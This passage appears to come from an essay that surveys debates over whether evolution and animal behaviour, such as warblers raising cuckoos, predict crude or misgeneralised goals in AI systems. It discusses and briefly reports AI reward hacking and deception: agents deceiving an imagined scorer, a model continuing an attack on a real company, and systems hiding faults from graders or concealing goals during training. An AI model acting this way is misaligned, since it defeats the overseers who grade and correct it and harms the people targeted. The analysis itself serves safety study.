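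Pope thinks human progress has been so fast because people began to pass on what they learned. Nearly everything an animal learns dies with it. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes a single step. Once people could pass on even one ten-thousandth of what they learned, culture would have advanced about 100,000 times faster than genes. AI developers can't get a comparable speedup this way, because they already put most of their computing power into one large network and keep the result, rather than training millions of small learners and deleting them all before each slight change to the design.

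Pope applies the same reasoning to goals. A person born today has learned from the modern world since birth, so Pope sees ancient and modern humans as two training runs on different data. On this view, comparing them can't show how one trained system behaves when its surroundings change. The usual account instead holds that evolution trained humans in one environment and that they now live in another, with goals that no longer fit.

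To show how little an analogy may be worth, he imagines a company whose cars sometimes explode. Investigators find that insane space clowns run the company and use landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers should learn almost nothing from this about the safety of their own cars.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, disagrees in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. He argues that an event can still be evidence when we know its cause, or we would have to throw out most historical comparisons. If civilisation had instead developed gradually over millions of years, and people had consciously tried to spread their genes, he thinks we would surely worry less about AI, so the actual history must be at least some reason to worry more. He also finds Pope's point about training runs less reassuring than Pope does. If a system's goals depend heavily on the data and conditions of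 its learning, then each new AI system, with new data and new methods, could turn out differently from the last.

Pope replied that the human sharp left turn would be strong evidence for a general tendency of learning systems if such a tendency had caused it. But he thinks the peculiar structure of evolution made the turn nearly certain with or without that tendency, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the turn is little evidence for it. He called Mowshowitz's alternative history almost impossible and said that, had it happened, it would overturn most of what he believes about learning. He would compare two cases by working out what caused each outcome and transferring only what he learns about the causes they share, rather than by judging their overall similarity. He thinks a human brain learning within one lifetime shares more useful causes with AI training than evolution does.

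The AI researcher Jan Kulveit disputed Pope's account of biology. Animals already pass on a lot without genes, through teaching, imitation, chemical signals before birth, and changes to their surroundings such as beaver dams. In parts of a monkey's cortex, about 10% of neurons respond both when the monkey acts and when it watches another do the same, which could support a great deal of imitation. If such channels are so useful and so common, it would be surprising for evolution to have left an enormous gain of this kind unused.

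Kulveit suggests that culture may have mattered because it started a second process of evolution, in which ideas such as fire and language spread and improved. He also imagines a world where reciting a particular 128-bit string gives an ancestor a magic spell that raises its fitness by 50%. People there could always have passed the string on, so the sudden progress would come from finding it. Since nobody knows how closely human history resembled this, Kulveit thinks Pope can't rule out a sudden jump in AI. He is also sceptical of strong conclusions in the other direction. Pope's defence is that animals' non-genetic channels for passing on information fill up and so give each generation a fixed head start, whereas human culture kept growing.

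Much of this dispute is about the speed of human progress, which has little to do with the warbler evidence. Mowshowitz's test is still useful for the question of goals. If biologists had found that no dummy could fool a skilled animal, people would have less reason to expect crude goals in AI. The finding that dummies do fool skilled animals must therefore be some evidence for crude goals, with a likelihood ratio above 1, although the test can't show that the ratio is large.

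Pope's point about training runs also depends on the animal. It applies strongly to humans and to imprinted goslings, whose adult attachments depend on what they meet when young, but only weakly to a newly hatched gull chick that pecks at a red rod. The chick has had almost no time to learn, so it is responding to an object from one environment with behavior that comes fairly directly from selection in another. This is much like testing a trained network on a new input. But the chick is a poor model of an AI system for a different reason, because its goals had to be encoded in the genome with the least help from learning.

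Some experimental evidence suggests that the two-level arrangement makes a difference. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* describes networks whose starting connections evolved through selection on how well each network performed after a period of learning. They learned very differently from networks shaped by training or simulated evolution alone. One reviewer thought it would have been more realistic to evolve them on a range of tasks and then test them on a particular one. The result supports Pope's claim that the level matters, but it doesn't show which arrangement produces cruder goals.

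### Seeing an exploit and retraining

A warbler population adapts to cuckoos only because birds that feed cuckoo chicks leave fewer descendants, whereas a developer can notice a fault in a model, work out its cause and change the training the same week. Pope uses the example of ice cream in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Ice cream didn't exist in the ancestral environment, so selection could not act against a craving for it. Developers can invent the equivalent of ice cream for a model, test whether the model pursues it, and penalise the model if it does.

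Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly making small changes that reduce its errors. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes comparing it to the breeding of domestic animals instead of natural selection, because breeders also choose the environments their animals face. Breeding has produced friendly dogs, and the optimist in *The Standard Analogy* expects that dogs bred for both intelligence and friendliness would stay roughly friendly even as they became smarter than us.

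But breeders have had some unpleasant surprises. When experimenters selected insects for small populations, the insects ate one another's larvae instead of breeding less. When breeders selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop, they got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay less. In both cases the breeders knew exactly what they wanted but selected for something slightly different, much as a developer does with a faulty test, even if the optimist is right that careful breeders could have foreseen the results.

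Foresight shrinks the ratio for faults that developers can find. It does much less for the others. Suppose a model has 100 exploitable weaknesses. Developers have a 90% chance of finding and fixing each of 50 easy ones in any round of testing, but only a 5% chance for each of the 50 hard ones. After five rounds, the number left is about

50 × 0.1⁵ + 50 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 0 + 39 = 39

By then, the tests would find only two or three new weaknesses a round. The model would look nearly finished because the easily found weaknesses were gone, but most of the hard ones would remain. KataGo's retraining went worse. After nine rounds, a new attacker could still find variations on the old ring attack. Retraining can also teach a model to hide a fault if the grader penalises only the visible version.

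### Understanding the grader

A warbler can't know that natural selection shaped it or do anything to weaken that selection. A capable AI system may know a lot about how its developers grade it, and could look for ways to get a good grade without doing the work. OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026 when they tried to deceive a scorer that they only imagined.

Early discussions of AI risk often used the example of a button that people press when they like what an AI has done. *The Standard Analogy* explains why an agent that cares about the button may become dangerous as it gets more capable. A weak agent can get presses only by behaving well, while a stronger one might trick people into pressing the button or seize it. This is another case in which greater skill makes a crude goal worse. Unlike most animals, the agent also looks for its own supernormal stimulus.

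Optimists answer that training strengthens behaviour the model has already tried and been rewarded for, rather than searching through every possible way of getting the button pressed. A model that never seized the button during training would never have been rewarded for seizing it. This answer is reasonable, provided the model hasn't learned more generally that rewards are what matter.

Understanding its training and its grader would not automatically make an AI system care about its score. It might care as little about the score as most people care about having as many descendants as possible. Whether it cares depends on the goal that training gave it.

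Self-knowledge affects the prior odds. Someone who thinks that capable systems will discover and exploit their graders has a reason to start with odds higher than 1 to 3, before considering any animals. Self-knowledge doesn't shrink the likelihood ratio, because a lack of it is not what made most animals' goals crude.

### Was fitness ever the target?

The dispute so far has rested on the assumption that evolution aimed at fitness and missed. Kaj Sotala, another writer on AI risk, denies that evolution aimed at fitness. He argues that selection acts on particular traits, and that fitness is only a measure of how strongly it favours them. In England, for example, selection favoured pale peppered moths until soot from factories blackened the trees they rested on. It then favoured dark moths, which had better camouflage and became common, and it favoured pale ones again when the air got cleaner.

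Sotala illustrates this with an imaginary breeder who likes pale moths. One gene has a pale version and a dark version, and each moth carries two copies. The breeder starts with 100 moths and lets some of them breed, and each moth that breeds passes on 100 copies of the gene.

| Moth's two copies | Number of moths | Number that breed | Pale copies passed on | Dark copies passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
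| Both pale | 36 | 36 | 3,600 | 0 |
| One of each | 48 | 36 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Both dark | 16 | 8 | 0 | 800 |

The moths started with 120 pale copies and 80 dark ones, so the pale version has a fitness of 5,400/120 = 45 and the dark version has a fitness of 2,600/80 = 32.5. The breeder wanted pale moths, and the fitness figures only measure how strongly the breeder favoured them, so it would be odd to say that the breeder was aiming for fitness.

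Sotala then argues that humans still largely pursue what selection favoured in them. They want sex, but they also want to have children and look after them. Foraging societies limited their families long before modern contraception, sometimes by infanticide, so weighing children against other things isn't new. In a 2022 survey he cites, 78% of people had or wanted children. He thinks an AI system trained consistently towards one thing may stick to it better than humans have stuck to the changing mixture of things that selection favoured.

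One critic replied that the moths' colour did not change at random. Each colour spread when it helped moths survive and reproduce, so survival and reproduction describe what selection favours better than any list of colours does. The same critic thinks it is not reassuring that the old drives remain, because the worry was always that an old drive would have new effects in new circumstances. Curiosity, altruism and fear of death existed long before they led people to eradicate smallpox, which our ancestors could not have attempted.

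Sotala accepts a modest version of the worry, that once a process has created a goal, the goal operates whether or not it still serves its original purpose. He rejects the stronger claim that human history gives us reason to expect AI systems to depart from their training so completely that we wouldn't recognise the result.

Under his redescription, the warbler's goal is still crude. If selection favoured feeding whatever gapes in the nest, then a warbler that feeds a cuckoo chick is doing exactly what selection favoured. Similarly, an AI system could do exactly what its graders rewarded, but that would be good only if the graders rewarded what the developers wanted.

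### Humans as a success for evolution

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell argues that humans, often used as a warning about AI alignment, are an example of alignment succeeding. There are about 8 billion humans and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, so by the number of gene copies, humans are more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical great ape. If intelligence usually led species to stop reproducing, we might have found the ruins of earlier civilisations that had died out this way, but we have found none. On this view, contraception hardly affects humans' evolutionary success.

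His critics object that he has the wrong score. Selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, even if the total falls. One of them describes a gene that slightly helps its carriers but harms every member of the species a little, including the carriers. To put numbers on this, let x be the share of animals with the gene, and suppose the average number of surviving offspring per animal is

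without the gene: 1.2 − 0.4x

with the gene: 1.05 × (1.2 − 0.4x)

Suppose a gene always gives its carriers 5% more offspring than other animals, but reduces every animal's reproduction as it becomes more common. The gene spreads because carriers always outreproduce the rest. While it is rare, the population grows by about 20% a generation. By the time every animal has it, the harm is large enough that even with the 5% advantage, each generation is only 1.05 × 0.8 = 0.84 times the size of the last, so selection has driven the species towards extinction. Cannell replied that selection also acts on whole groups and species, which limits genes like this one. His critics accept this but think selection within a species is far stronger.

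Even by Cannell's measure, animals can succeed with crude goals. Reed warblers survive as a species although some of them raise cuckoos every year, because most nests contain no cuckoo. A simple rule that usually works can be enough for a species to survive, but it may not be enough for people who depend on an AI system in the rare case where its rule fails badly.

### Does selection work against simple goals?

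*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 essay published under the name lumpenspace, argues that highly intelligent agents are unlikely to keep simple goals, which it calls "thin". The standard example is making as many paperclips as possible. A thin goal isn't necessarily easy to satisfy with fakes, since a machine with this goal might check very carefully that its paperclips are real. The essay accepts that a brilliant paperclip-maker is possible but disputes that competition and self-improvement would tend to produce one.

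On this argument, a thin goal such as making paperclips is hard to keep. As the agent learns more physics, it has to keep translating "paperclip" into its new understanding of the world. It also has to go on valuing paperclips after learning that this value is an accident of its training, and refuse changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptable. It competes with agents that value intelligence and power directly and don't have these difficulties. On this view, agents that pursue greater intelligence for its own sake should therefore win. Part of the evidence is that the human urge to explore the next valley has grown into a wish to map radiation from the early universe.

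The author considers lock-in the strongest objection. An agent with a foolish goal might win once, early on, and then prevent any competitor from arising. The author replies that keeping such power would take enormous intelligence, since the agent would have to repair itself, control its descendants and anticipate unfamiliar threats. That may be true, but an agent can use intelligence for all these purposes without coming to value it for its own sake.

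Other critics questioned whether selection favours intelligence. They argued that thinking uses energy, so selection should remove any intelligence that doesn't bring enough benefit to justify the energy it uses. Ants do very well with little intelligence, and simple machines that copy themselves quickly and consume everything in reach might come to dominate. The author replied that humans could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt. Some readers also complained that few people make the claim the essay disputes, because Bostrom's thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones competition will produce.

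The animal evidence gives the essay little support. People have kept their crude goals alongside their richer ones, and the warblers' different standards for eggs and chicks seem to depend on how much harm an error does rather than on any general pressure towards intelligence. The argument also works only if agents compete freely and redesign themselves over a long period. Today, developers decide which models to keep, so a thin goal could last as long as it doesn't bother them.

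Even if the argument is right, the AI systems that win the competition might be no safer. Its author says they may be indifferent to human survival. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper on natural selection and AI, describes selection as ruthlessly competitive and notes that cooperation evolves only under specific conditions. It suggests that intelligent aliens might therefore share human vices such as selfishness and a hunger for power. Competition strong enough to remove thin goals from AI systems might well introduce these vices.

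### How human-like do safe motives need to be?

Carlsmith thinks it quite likely that AI systems will have strange motives, whatever the merits of the evolutionary analogy, but he questions how much this matters. He accepts that a slightly wrong goal could lead to disaster if a superintelligent system pursued it over the long term with all its ability. But he thinks developers should instead be trying to build systems that follow instructions and refuse to deceive people, to resist being shut down or to seize power.

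A refusal of this kind applies to actions, so the system doesn't need to share human hopes for the distant future. It also doesn't need to refuse for human reasons. Carlsmith compares such a system to an image classifier that recognises cats in a slightly inhuman way. Someone can construct a picture that fools the classifier but not a person, and the classifier may still be reliable enough for practical use. He also thinks people who count strange behaviour in new situations as evidence of danger should count good behaviour in new situations as evidence of safety.

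He still worries that a system with some long-term goal might find a harmful plan that its refusals don't cover, or might behave well during training to hide its goal. He adds that strange motives make it harder to predict what a system will do in untested situations, and that people may not get a second attempt after some mistakes. He calls it extremely dangerous to depend on smarter-than-human systems with such motives, and would want to stop doing so as soon as possible.

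For Carlsmith's purposes, then, even a fairly crude motive might be safe. Some reed warblers limit how long they will feed a chick, and this crude rule works against cuckoos because it depends only on the passage of time, which a cuckoo can't disguise. But an AI system that refuses to attack real companies has to notice that a company is real, and Claude Mythos 5 continued its attack until the evidence was unmistakable.
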